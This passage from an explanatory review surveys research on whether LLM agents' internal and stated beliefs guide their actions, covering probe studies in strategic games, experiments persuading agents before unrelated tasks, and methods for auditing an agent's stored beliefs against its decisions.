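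The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They trained probes to predict hidden facts from the activations just before each move, and separately asked the models about the same facts in words. The probes were more accurate than the models' statements on four of the five facts tested. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder way of reading the activations.

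A probe trained on correct answers extracts the information in the activations that best predicts those answers, but the model may not use that information. The researchers call the probe's output an "internal belief" in this limited sense. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use also requires that the model use the information.

The researchers used the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to measure how closely belief updates followed Bayes's rule. In early rounds, internal beliefs followed it more closely than stated ones, but both later became less coherent. The coefficient for internal beliefs fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn of the other two. Llama's internal beliefs changed by about the right amount at first and too little later. The stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose activations the researchers couldn't read, also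 became less coherent, but more slowly.

The link from belief to action was even weaker. Suppose action A yields 8 if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while action B always yields 5. If a model assigns a 70% probability to the opponent playing A, action A has an expected payoff of 6.2, so the model should choose it. In about 95% of matrix games, the best response to the model's internal belief had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play. The same pattern held for stated beliefs. Llama achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play.

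The 95% is the share of games in which the model's play could be improved, not the share in which it picked the wrong action. The researchers scored play by the probability the model gave each action, so a model that gave the better action 99% would still count as improvable. They report that the conclusion also holds when they consider only the model's most likely action. But they drew the payoffs at random, so in about half the games one action has the higher payoff whatever the opponent does. In those games, the model doesn't need a belief about the opponent to choose well, so a bad move can't come from ignoring one.

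Part of the problem came from the names of the actions. Llama often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was called A, but a lower and widely varying probability when it was called B. This is a failure to turn a belief into an action, like the planning error in the betting example.

Another result suggests that a model may act well without using the belief that the researchers looked for. In one version of the matrix game, the opponent was one of two types with different payoffs. Llama chose the best action in 94% of these games, more often than in versions where the prompt described each type's strategy. Yet this was the version in which the opponent's type was hardest to read from Llama's activations. The researchers suggest that the model may have chosen its move directly from the history of play.

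Shifting the models' activations towards a different belief about the opponent's strategy changed their play in the expected direction in around 70% of matrix games, where chance would give 50%. For gpt-oss in poker, the figure was about 50%. Writing the internal belief into the prompt had a larger effect on the models' choices but didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

A newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, did better in simple games. The best response to its own stated belief would have improved on its play in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three.

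### Persuasion about an unrelated subject

A belief might also affect how an agent acts on unrelated tasks. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) argued with agents about a controversial claim, such as whether online privacy needs government mandates, and then gave them an unrelated coding or web-research task. Other agents had a neutral conversation with the same structure, or no conversation, before the task. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. The table gives averages.

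| Measure | No conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding time | 21 s | 51 s | 25 s |
| Web research time | 83 s | 61 s | 96 s |
| Searches | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Different pages visited | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Different sites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Jeong and colleagues found that persuasion lengthened web research by only 15% compared with no conversation, and by 56% compared with neutral conversation. They emphasize the larger figure, but the neutral conversation produced the odd results, since agents exposed to persuasion behaved much like agents that had no conversation.

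Whether the agent changed its mind also made little difference to its web activity, which rose in much the same way when the persuasion worked and when it failed. The combinations of personality prompt and persuasive tactic that persuaded agents most often didn't reliably produce larger changes in behaviour. The conversation seems to have affected the agents' behaviour, but there is little sign that adopting a new belief did.

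In a second experiment, the researchers skipped the persuasion and wrote the agent's position into the prompt just before the web task. Agents described as believing the claim made an average of 3.2 searches and visited 4.4 pages, compared with 4.4 searches and 5.2 pages for agents described as disbelieving it. Agents given neutral text had about the same averages as the disbelieving agents. The number of different sites visited hardly differed between groups.

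This is better evidence that the content of a written belief can alter behaviour, although a view on privacy law gives an agent no reason to search less on another topic. The wording may be responsible, since text that expresses agreement might make a model search less, whatever the claim. Researchers could test this by stating the same view both as belief in a claim and as disbelief in its opposite.

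### Auditing an agent through its belief record

An agent's belief record shows only what the agent or its code wrote there. Belief Engine's stored stances closely matched what its debaters wrote, but that test did not compare the stances with the debaters' choices.

An auditor can test whether a stored number guides action by changing it. She could copy the purchasing agent, lower "this supplier is reliable" from 0.9 to 0.3 in the copy, change nothing else and offer both agents the same order. The order should be worthwhile at 0.9 but not at 0.3, because otherwise even a perfectly consistent agent would make the same decision at both. If the two agents repeatedly make the same decision, something other than the stored number is driving it, perhaps the raw history in the prompt. If their decisions differ, the number has some influence, though other parts of the context may have more.

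An auditor can also check an agent's stated beliefs against its past decisions. If the agent bought a ticket on punctual delivery at 50 cents and refused it at 70, its choices fit a credence between 0.5 and 0.7, provided it cared only about expected winnings. The auditor would then need to explain a recorded credence of 0.9. The auditor should make this comparison late in long runs as well as at the start, since the models in the strategic games updated their beliefs less coherently as play went on.

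Reading agents' messages cannot replace these checks. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) found that many shifts in agents' beliefs left no trace in the text they exchanged. An auditor of several agents therefore has to measure each agent's beliefs at intervals and log what that agent had read before each measurement.

A designer can also make an agent's actions match its stored beliefs by having code choose the action. The code would compare the stored probability with λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for being wrong, and place the order only if the probability was higher. Every decision would then follow exactly from the record, but so would any mistake caused by an error in the stored number. At Qwen3-Next's average stated confidence of 0.94, the code would answer even with a penalty of 10, which sets the threshold at about 0.91, on an exam where the model's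 calibration error was 0.82.
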